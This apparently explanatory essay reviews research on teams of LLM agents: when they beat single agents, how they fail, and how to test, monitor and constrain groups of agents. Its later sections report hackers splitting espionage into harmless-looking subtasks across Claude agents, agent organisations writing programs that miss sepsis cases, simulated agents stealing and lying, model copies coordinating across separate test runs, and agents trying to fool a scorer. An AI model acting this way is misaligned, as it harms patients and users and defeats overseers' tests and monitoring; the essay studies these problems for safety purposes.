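Kim and colleagues fitted a 20-term formula that was better at predicting the best arrangement of agents than at predicting scores. Its terms included the model's general ability, the number of tools, a single agent's score and the amount of communication. On configurations left out of the fitting, it accounted for 37 per cent of the variation in scores. A simpler version using only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents accounted for 36 per cent, so measuring coordination added little to the score predictions. But the full formula picked the best arrangement for 87 per cent of the left-out configurations, compared with 20 per cent for a random guess and 54 per cent for a rule based on ability alone.

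Those configurations came from the same six sets of tasks. When Kim and colleagues tried three newer models on web research, the formula recommended the hybrid for all three, but teams with a coordinator or a discussion did better each time. With GPT-5.2, the hybrid scored 39 per cent, while a single agent scored 45.

Teams gain less when a single agent working alone already does well, with little or no benefit once it succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of tasks. Of the study's findings, this one held up best under statistical checks. The finance result fits it, since a single agent scored only 35 per cent there. But a single agent scored no higher on command-line tasks, where the coordinator made results worse, so a low score alone does not justify using a team.

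Larger teams also have more messages to read. If every agent reads every other agent's messages, three agents read 6 messages in total per round and ten agents read 90. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that token use (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write) grew with the square of the team's size, while performance rose to a peak and then declined.

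### When one member knows best

Discussion should help a team when one member knows the answer and the others listen. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues at Stanford, Emory and Apple (2026) tested this with teams of four agents that talked for four rounds and then voted. In one task, the agents ranked 15 items by their value for survival after an imagined crash landing on the Moon. One agent, the expert, received NASA's reasoning about every item.

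The teams' rankings had 79 per cent more error than the expert's. When the researchers told everyone who the expert was, the figure was 82 per cent, so identifying the expert had not been the problem. On a similar task about a shipwreck, the figures were 56 and 59 per cent. Pappu and colleagues cite earlier psychology studies in which human teams usually matched their expert once they knew who it was.

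In the transcripts, agents looked for a middle position. In one, the expert explained why a portable heater was of little use on the sunlit side of the Moon and refused to rank it higher. Another agent praised the argument but proposed a compromise. Errors on the Moon task were larger in teams that compromised more and smaller in teams that deferred more to the expert.

In the experiments, this got worse as teams grew from two to four to eight members, because averaging gives the expert less weight in a larger team. Suppose the expert correctly ranks an item twelfth and everyone else ranks it fourth. If a team of four averages its rankings, it places the item sixth, which leaves three-quarters of the error. A team of eight places it fifth, which leaves seven-eighths. Averaging also limits the damage one bad member can do, and teams with a member instructed to sabotage the ranking did only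 slightly worse.

Pappu and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable makes them compromise, but they did not compare models with and without that training. These experiments also used small, old models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Stronger models did better on 100 problems from each of five standard tests. Here, the expert on each problem was the team member that did best on it.

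| Test | Team not told | Team told | Best single model | Always following the best member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad knowledge (MMLU Pro) | 86% | 86% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | 76% | 83% | 78% | 88.8% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 51% | 60% | 52% | 62.3% |
| Very hard questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 28% | 36% | 29% | 47.5% |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 63% | 75% | 73.5% | 79.0% |

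Teams that were told who the expert was beat the best single model on four of the five tests. Teams that were not told fell short by 6.3 to 41.1 per cent, based on comparing the second column with the last. The paper's conclusion wrongly attributes those figures to teams that were told.

That success is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose which model to name by checking how each had done on the same problem. No real team would have that hint. On the very hard questions, following the hint would have scored 47.5 per cent, but the teams scored only 36 per cent after discussion. Without the hint, teams roughly matched the best single model on four tests and did much worse than it in mathematics. Discussion did help the mathematics groups in *Physics of Agents*, but those groups started from intuitive answers.

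### How teams fail, and how alike their members are

Teams can also fail in ways other than compromise. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues collected more than 1,600 records of runs from seven popular systems for building teams, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026). They identified 14 types of failure in three groups: flaws in system design, breakdowns between agents, and poor checking of results. Agents ignored their instructions, repeated finished steps, failed to ask when something was unclear, or approved wrong results. Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models would not fix everything, because even an organisation of capable people can fail if it is badly structured. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), which seems to describe an earlier version of the study, adds that clearer roles and better coordination were not enough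 either.

A list of what goes wrong in teams does not show that teamwork was the cause, because a single agent can also repeat a step or approve its own wrong result. Withholding information from another agent and ignoring another agent's input are among the few listed failures that clearly need more than one agent. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same list to runs of its own system and put these two at 0.8 and 1.9 per cent, compared with 15.7 per cent for repeated steps. Other systems may differ, but the figures suggest that some apparent failures of teamwork are failures of individual agents.

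Checking and voting also depend on members making different mistakes, and using different models is an obvious way to achieve this. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) casts doubt on that approach, arguing that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. In its best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time, the answers supposedly fell into just two clusters.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined that example with several methods and did not find two clusters. They also object that the original study compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, a comparison that makes almost any set of answers look alike. Some similarity remained under a stricter comparison, and different prompting reliably increased variety. They leave open whether the hivemind is real.

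Identical mistakes matter more to a team than similar metaphors, and the evidence for them is more direct. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but their majority vote scored 84.3 per cent, below the best model's 90.5 per cent. Weaker models in the vote probably explain part of that gap. Even so, agreement among most of the 15 would have given a lawyer less reason for confidence than the same agreement among models that made their mistakes independently.

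### One agent with the same budget

When a team of agents outperforms a single agent, teamwork may not be the reason. A team usually does more computation, and its prompts may contain good advice that would have helped one agent just as much. Sceptics therefore want teams compared with a single agent that has the same amount of computation and equally careful instructions.

Tran and Kiela (2026) did this in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, using questions that require combining several facts. They limited the total number of thinking tokens, which models use to reason before answering, and divided the same allowance among the members of each team. The table averages the results over four models and two sets of questions.

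| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Chain | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

A single agent clearly beat the chain of agents once it had enough tokens to reason with. Its advantage over a debate between agents had almost disappeared at 10,000 tokens, so the paper's title slightly overstates the result.

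Tran and Kiela give a theoretical reason to expect this. A message that an agent writes from its source material cannot contain more information about the answer than the material does. An ideal agent that reads everything can therefore do at least as well as one that reads only messages. But real models use long or messy material imperfectly. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70 per cent of the tokens in the material with random ones, the chain did better than one agent. The argument also applies only when the team works from the same material as the single agent, so it does not cover workers who find new information, as the financial analysts did.

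There is good evidence that better instructions can replace a team. Tran and Kiela told one agent to list the ambiguities in a question and choose an interpretation before answering. This raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on the harder set of questions, with 2,000 tokens, from 33.4 to 36.9 per cent, above the debate's 34.9. The instruction did not reliably help the open models. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared automatic improvement of one agent with a full team led by a planner. The single agent gained 9.7 percentage points and the team 11.2, a difference well within chance. When the team had two to three times as much computation, it only tied with one agent, at 73.9 per cent.

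*PACE* (2026) pools 474 comparisons from eight studies in which the single agent could also use extra attempts or a budget matching the team's. On average, teams did about 4 percentage points worse than single agents. The studies include Tran and Kiela's, so this result partly relies on the same evidence. *PACE* also recommends giving the single agent any tool the team has for verifying answers.

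Results with current models are mixed. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) compared Claude Opus 5.5 with and without helpers on two tests of writing whole programs. Helpers raised the score from 90.7 to 95.5 on one test, at 3.1 times the cost, and lowered it from 94.4 to 90.5 on the other, at 1.4 times the cost. Each test had only ten tasks, with one run per task. The gain came where one agent already scored far above 45 per cent, but the comparison was not at equal cost. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 gained nothing from a team under minimal guidance, because the lead agent almost never delegated. With more guidance it gained modestly, at about twice the cost. The weaker Haiku 4.5 delegated readily but did no better than it did alone.

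Comparisons between teams and single agents depend heavily on which tokens are held equal. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) counts everything the agents write, including hidden reasoning and messages to each other. Kim and colleagues matched only reasoning tokens. They report that teams with a coordinator succeeded about as often as one agent but had less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens, so the teams apparently used about three times as many total tokens. Counting all tokens would make the teams' gains on financial tasks look less efficient.

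Teams look better when time is limited. *Agensh* (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol six hours on five demanding tasks. One agent passed 19.3 per cent of the tests, 8 agents passed 20.7 per cent and 128 passed 28.8 per cent. A company in a hurry might pay for that improvement, but the result does not show that 128 agents are a better use of money than one agent with more time.

Some recent studies do find gains at equal cost. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) ran several teams side by side and kept the best result. This beat both a collection of single agents and one large team on the same budget. Teams based on Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, also beat five GPT-5.6 Sol agents at the same price on four of eight tasks.

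The explanation is that GPT-5.6 Sol scored well but varied little from run to run, and keeping only the best result helps more when results vary. Suppose one system averages 45 points with a standard deviation of 2, and another averages 40 with a standard deviation of 8. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of five runs of the first will average about 47, and the best of eight runs of the second about 51. This works only if something can reliably pick out the best result, such as a program that checks a proof. Without such a check, a developer would do better with the first system, which has the higher average.

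A single agent may also stop finding better solutions before its budget runs out. In *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026), agents wrote fast code for graphics processors. On two of the tasks, Claude Code working alone soon stopped improving, while the team continued to find better solutions as it used more of its budget.

Nearly all the teams described here used models that had not been trained to work together. *s³* (2026) trained agents together, rewarded them for the group's result, and compared them with independent agents that had the same training and token budgets. The agents trained together did better, even in teams larger than the one they had trained in. Cooperation broke down when each agent was rewarded only for its own result. Training agents together with a shared reward is one way to tune a whole group, as some process seems to tune a lobster's neurons.

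## Well-behaved agents in groups: testing and designing the whole system

A team of agents can do its work well and still behave worse than its members would alone. Developers mostly train and test models one at a time, so it matters whether good conduct is *compositional*, meaning that a group of well-behaved agents is always well behaved as a group.

Some rules are compositional, meaning that a group follows them if each member does. If none of a company's agents can send email outside the company, a group of them can't either. But if ten agents may each spend £1,000, they can spend £10,000 together without any of them exceeding its limit. In general, a ban on a particular action carries over from the members to the group, but a limit on the combined effect of many actions does not.

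Hackers have already exploited this. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group known as GTG-1002 had used its Claude models for cyber espionage. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the hackers had Claude split the work into harmless-looking tasks and pass them to other Claude agents. An agent that refused everything it recognised as harmful could still have helped. The foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation between AI systems, thinks Hammond and colleagues anticipated such incidents in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025).

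Those hackers were trying to misuse the agents. It is less obvious that a group of agents would behave badly when an ordinary customer makes an ordinary request.

### A consultancy and a software team

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethics. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic or at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The researchers call a team an "AI organization" if its agents have different roles, communicate and work towards a common goal. In the main experiments, every agent was a copy of Claude Opus 4.1.

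Ten of the tasks asked a consultancy for help with a business goal, such as increasing a bank's profits from loans or selling more painkillers. Shen and colleagues based them on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies, so each had a tempting solution that a regulator considered illegal. In the organisations, agents acting as managers, specialists and interns emailed each other, and one agent wrote the proposal. The single agent received a list of the same roles and was told to imagine their discussion before writing. Other language models graded each proposal for business value and for ethics, using principles adapted from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for Claude.

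In the other two tasks, the agents had to write software, which the researchers could score by running it. One program had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A quarter of the patients in the data had sepsis, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The agents had to keep down both the average cost and the share of sepsis cases missed.

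These aims conflict. If discharging a patient costs 1 unit, a perfect program treats exactly the 25 patients in every 100 who have sepsis, at an average cost of 2.75 units per patient. A program that misses five of those 25 costs 2.40 units per patient, so it looks 13 per cent cheaper.

Shen and colleagues ran this task 50 times with organisations and 50 times with single agents. The organisations wrote most of the cheapest programs, and those programs missed the most cases of sepsis. On a scale from 0 to 1, the organisations' average ethics score was 0.15 lower than the single agents', and their business score was 0.16 higher. The results were similar for a program that recommended news articles, where false stories tended to attract more views. On the consultancy tasks, the difference in ethics scores was 0.48.

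Refusals explain part of the consultancy result, because a single agent that refused to write a proposal received a perfect ethics score. But when the researchers removed all refusals, 78 per cent of the difference remained. They also asked people who were not experts in ethics to rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written each one. The average rating was 0.72 for single agents and 0.38 for organisations, compared with 0.85 and 0.42 from the automatic graders. The automatic graders may therefore exaggerate the difference somewhat, but the human raters also found one.

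### How concerns disappear inside a team

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts to find out what had gone wrong. Managers divided the work into narrow tasks and often did not think to include ethical limits. Agents with broad roles raised concerns, while those assigned to financial projections or web searches did their work without considering its consequences. A single agent given the whole problem always discussed the ethics.

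When agents did raise ethical concerns, others often ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. They also stopped writing to agents that refused to take part, so the final proposal came from those still willing to work on it. An agent working alone can stop a task by refusing it, but in these organisations a refusal only changed who did the work.

Reviews were not much help. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and sign off. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced program itself but approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict. Shen and colleagues report that adding more review did not close the gap between organisations and single agents.

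The explanations are less certain than the gap, because they rest on reading transcripts. Researchers could test them directly by giving every agent in the organisation the whole brief, including the ethical limits, and seeing whether the gap shrinks. Rearranging the organisation seems less promising. Across the 90 consultancies the researchers tried, the gap did not depend strongly on the number of agents (3 to 16), their roles or their lines of communication.

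Even when told to ignore ethics, single agents on the hospital task consistently refused to discharge patients whose lives were in danger. Organisations of agents given the same instruction were more willing to discharge them to save money.

### Ten agents in a simulated town

Some agents will work together for weeks, unlike a consultancy that disbands once it has written its proposal. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) simulated a town where ten agents lived together for 15 days. The agents had more than 120 tools, which they could use to talk, vote, do research and earn the energy they needed to survive. They could also punch each other, steal and burn down buildings, although their instructions prohibited violence, theft, arson and deception.

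The researchers ran five worlds with the same rules. In four, all ten agents used the same model. The fifth mixed two Claude agents, two GPT-5-mini agents, three Gemini agents and three Grok agents. The last two columns of the table count only punches, thefts and arson.

| Model | Agents alive after 15 days in its own world | Share of actions that were crimes, own world | Share of actions that were crimes, mixed world |
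|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0% | 0.04% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Good behaviour was not enough to keep one group of agents alive. The GPT-5-mini agents committed only two crimes in their own world, but they neglected to gather energy and all died within seven days.

The result that attracted most attention was that Claude agents were peaceful in their own world but turned to intimidation and theft in the mixed one. Emergence AI, which built the simulation, reports this in *EMERGENCE WORLD* and suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. The two Claude agents in the mixed world committed only three crimes in 8,168 actions, and the same agent committed all three. At that rate, ten equally active Claude agents would have committed about 15 crimes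 in their own world, so the absence of crime there is probably not just luck. But we cannot tell from one agent's three crimes whether it was imitating its neighbours, retaliating against them or doing something else.

Claude agents also broke some rules in their own world. They often told others that they had no credits left and would shut down without help. Akkil and colleagues checked these claims against the accounts and found that 18 were false, more than in any other world. They found no confirmed deception by Claude agents in the mixed world, so the pattern for lying was the opposite of the pattern for crimes.

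Grok's behaviour changed much more than Claude's, and it improved. Grok agents committed crimes about a tenth as often in the mixed world as in their own. Akkil and colleagues suggest that better-behaved neighbours restrained them. Alternatively, Grok agents in their own world may have been mostly responding to each other's attacks.

Akkil and colleagues counted 237 crimes in the mixed world, fewer than the models' separate records would predict. If every agent had committed crimes at the per-action rate typical of its model's own world, there would have been roughly 385. Two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237. This supports the broader point Akkil and colleagues make, that an agent's conduct depends partly on the agents around it, but here mixing models made most of the agents behave better.

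All of these figures are uncertain. The researchers ran each world several times but published the details of only one run. They say the general character of each world was the same every time, although the numbers varied. The company's post gives 352 crimes for the mixed world, not 237. The models were cheaper versions, so their makers' best models might behave differently.

Emergence AI also has a commercial interest in the subject. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (Angelo, 2026) describes the company as a startup that sells AI to businesses. Emergence AI concludes its post by arguing that future AI systems need formally verified safety architectures, meaning software limits that engineers have mathematically proved to work, and it may gain if customers agree. The argument could still be right, but the experiment did not compare worlds with and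 without such limits.

### How far better models would help

Claims about the risks of groups can be too vague to test. Akkil and colleagues conclude that safety needs to be "an ecosystem property", a phrase that could cover anything from hundreds of arsons to three crimes in 8,168 actions. A useful claim specifies a harm, how often it happens and what the group is being compared with. Shen and colleagues make such a claim when they compare the sepsis cases missed by an organisation's program with those missed by a single agent's program.

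A sceptic could accept their results and still expect the problem to disappear as models improve. Their study supports that expectation surprisingly well. They repeated the experiments with Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model, and estimated how much of the gap it closed. The table gives each system's ethics score relative to a single Opus 4.1 agent, based on those estimates.

| Task | Opus 4.1 organisation | Single Opus 4.5 agent | Opus 4.5 organisation |
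|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.48 | +0.07 | +0.02 |
| Sepsis | −0.15 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| News | −0.14 | +0.21 | +0.07 |

Organisations of the newer model did at least as well as a single agent of the older one on every kind of task, and almost as well as a single agent of the newer model on two of the three. Their advantage in business shrank considerably, from 0.55 to 0.06 on the consultancy tasks, for example. This suggests the older organisations had been more effective partly because they proposed things that a single agent would have rejected.

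The problem did not disappear completely. On the news task, organisations remained 0.14 behind single agents, although both had improved. Some organisations of Opus 4.5 agents also wrote proposals with very low ethics scores for two of the consultancy tasks, one about a car plant in Detroit and one about public opinion before an election. These proposals hardly affect the average, but they would matter to a client who received one.

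Among other models, Shen and colleagues found similarly large gaps with Claude Sonnet 4 but no general gap with OpenAI's models. For GPT-4.1, the lack of a gap is not reassuring, because its agents scored badly on ethics even when they worked alone. GPT-5-mini agents often could not send emails in the right format, so their organisations barely functioned. The study's conference version was titled *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, and the later change from "are" to "can be" fits these results better.

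The sceptic is therefore probably right that better models would remove a large part of the problem. But without testing the organisations, nobody could have known which tasks would improve, since single Opus 4.5 agents also did well on the task where the gap remained.

Some failures would also persist even if every agent improved. In August 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous uses and behaviour of the company's models, published eight experiments in which several copies of Claude shared an environment. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) describes one in which three copies had contradictory tasks on the same software. The team warned that such conflicts can escalate into sabotage. Making each agent more faithful to its user would not remove the conflict, and might make it worse. A company also cannot improve the outside agents that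 its own agents meet on the internet.

### A test plan for a population

Akkil and colleagues recommend certifying models in mixtures like the ones people will use. They support this partly with theorems that they believe show training and filtering cannot guarantee the safety of a general-purpose model. But those theorems apply equally to a model working alone, so the case for testing groups has to rest on measured differences between groups and single agents, like those on the sepsis task.

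Suppose a hospital wants a team of agents to write and maintain its sepsis program. The tester should first decide what counts as a failure, such as a program that misses more than 2 per cent of cases, and then measure how often a single agent fails with the same brief and budget. Without that baseline, the tester might mistake a weakness of the model for a failure of teamwork.

The next step is to measure how one agent responds to what it would see from its teammates, as researchers did to predict how opinions and posts spread. For example, a tester could show a reviewer the same flawed program many times, with and without a colleague's approval. If a reviewer catches the flaw 60 per cent of the time when nobody else has commented, three independent reviewers would all miss it only 6 per cent of the time (0.4³). But if seeing an approval lowers the catch rate to 20 per cent, three reviewers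 working in turn, with the later ones seeing earlier approvals, would all miss it 26 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8).

Expecting a review can also change how the author works. Suppose an author leaves a serious flaw in 10 per cent of programs when working alone, but in 30 per cent when expecting a review. If one reviewer catches 60 per cent of the flaws, 12 per cent of programs still have one, which is more than with no review. These numbers are made up, but the tester could measure the real ones by giving a single agent different prompts.

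Such measurements give a forecast for the whole team, which the tester should then compare with real runs. These runs should vary the number of agents, the mix of models and who can communicate with whom, because each has reversed or greatly changed results in earlier experiments. Testing every combination is usually impossible, because even four models and ten agents give 286 mixes before anyone assigns roles. The tester can start with the mixes most likely in practice and those with the worst forecasts.

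Each combination needs many runs. A team that fails 26 per cent of the time would still pass ten runs in a row about once in every 20 attempts, and it takes about 300 runs without a failure to be equally confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. A run with 100 agents counts as one run, not 100, because the agents influence each other. One published run of each simulated town is therefore very little evidence of how often such towns go wrong.

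The tester should also look for tipping points by changing one condition in small steps. Shen and colleagues varied the proportion of agents told to ignore ethics and found that organisations with fewer of them had better ethics scores. But they fitted a straight line to the results, which would hide any sudden jump. A better test would raise the proportion gradually, letting the team settle after each step, and then lower it again. If bad conduct continued after these agents were gone, removing them in a real emergency would not be enough to stop it.

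### Watching the system in use

No test will cover everything that deployed agents encounter, so someone has to keep monitoring them. Contact between agents that should be separate is particularly important to watch for. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate across different test runs. They had also used accounts on the software-sharing site GitHub that other agents had created, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation. Such contact can let supposedly separate runs affect each other's results, which makes the tests less reliable.

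Companies will want AI models to do much of the monitoring, but these models make mistakes too. Akkil and colleagues used a language model to search their logs for deception, then checked the 81 items it flagged against the simulation's records. They confirmed 50, rejected 14 and could not check the other 17. Some of the false alarms were truthful reports of theft, so an operator who punished every flagged agent would have discouraged agents from reporting crimes.

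Judging agents by what they said would also have exaggerated the amount of corruption. Agents in the Grok world made about 25 offers to buy votes, but only two deals went through across all five worlds, and in one of those the recipient returned the money. Unsuccessful offers may still be worth knowing about, but they should not be counted as bought votes.

It is unclear how much warning an operator would get. Akkil and colleagues noticed that the five worlds had diverged within the first week, and think early signs could predict how a population will end up. In its post, Emergence AI concludes almost the opposite, that groups of agents can collapse so suddenly that monitoring may come too late. Five worlds are too few to settle this, especially since the researchers already knew how each had ended when they looked for early signs.

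### Design choices and their costs

An operator can also prevent some failures, most reliably by enforcing limits in software. In the simulated town, the program blocked any attempt to vote outside the town hall. The ban on theft was only an instruction, and agents in several worlds broke it. The researchers could have stopped all theft by removing the tool for it, but they would have learned less about how the agents behave.

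Enforced limits work only for what their designers foresee and can define. A limit on single actions would not have stopped GTG-1002, because each task looked harmless. A limit on the final result can catch more. For example, a hospital could automatically reject any program that misses more than 2 per cent of sepsis cases in a set of records the agents have never seen. This would catch a dangerous program even if every reviewer had approved it. But the hospital would need reliable records and would have to protect them from the agents, because the agents in the July incident spent days trying to fool a scorer. It would also have no protection against harms it had not thought to measure.

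Limiting shared memory would make it harder for mistakes and dangerous methods to spread as they did in the July incident. But without any shared record, agents would repeat work and lose what others had learned. An operator could compromise by deleting old entries or by dividing agents into groups with separate records. As with the banks in separate groups, some failures would then stay within one group, but useful discoveries would also spread more slowly.

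Using several different models makes shared mistakes somewhat less likely, but it can also introduce bad behaviour that a group made up only of the best model would not have had. The Claude world had no crimes, while the mixed world had hundreds, mostly by two Gemini agents. Diversity is probably most useful for checking work, because a different model may notice what the model that did the work tends to overlook.

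Developers can also train agents to work in groups, as OpenAI already does. Such training could reward agents for objecting when a colleague does something wrong. Training that rewards only joint success may make agents too willing to go along with others, including strangers' agents that are trying to manipulate them.

The last option is to slow agents down, for example by pausing the whole group when activity rises sharply, as circuit breakers pause a market. Akkil and colleagues argue that people cannot review every action without losing the speed that makes agents worth using. They are probably right, but people could still review some actions. The group in the July incident exchanged about 14,000 messages and files a day. About 15 people, each checking two a minute for eight hours, could have looked at them all, though many messages were hard for an outsider to understand.

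Slowing a large team of agents would reduce its main advantage, which is finishing sooner. A hospital that updates its sepsis program once a month can wait an extra day, but a team defending a computer network against an attack may not be able to wait an hour. A pause also helps only if somebody uses it to investigate and has the authority to stop the agents. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs before the July attack but let the test continue.
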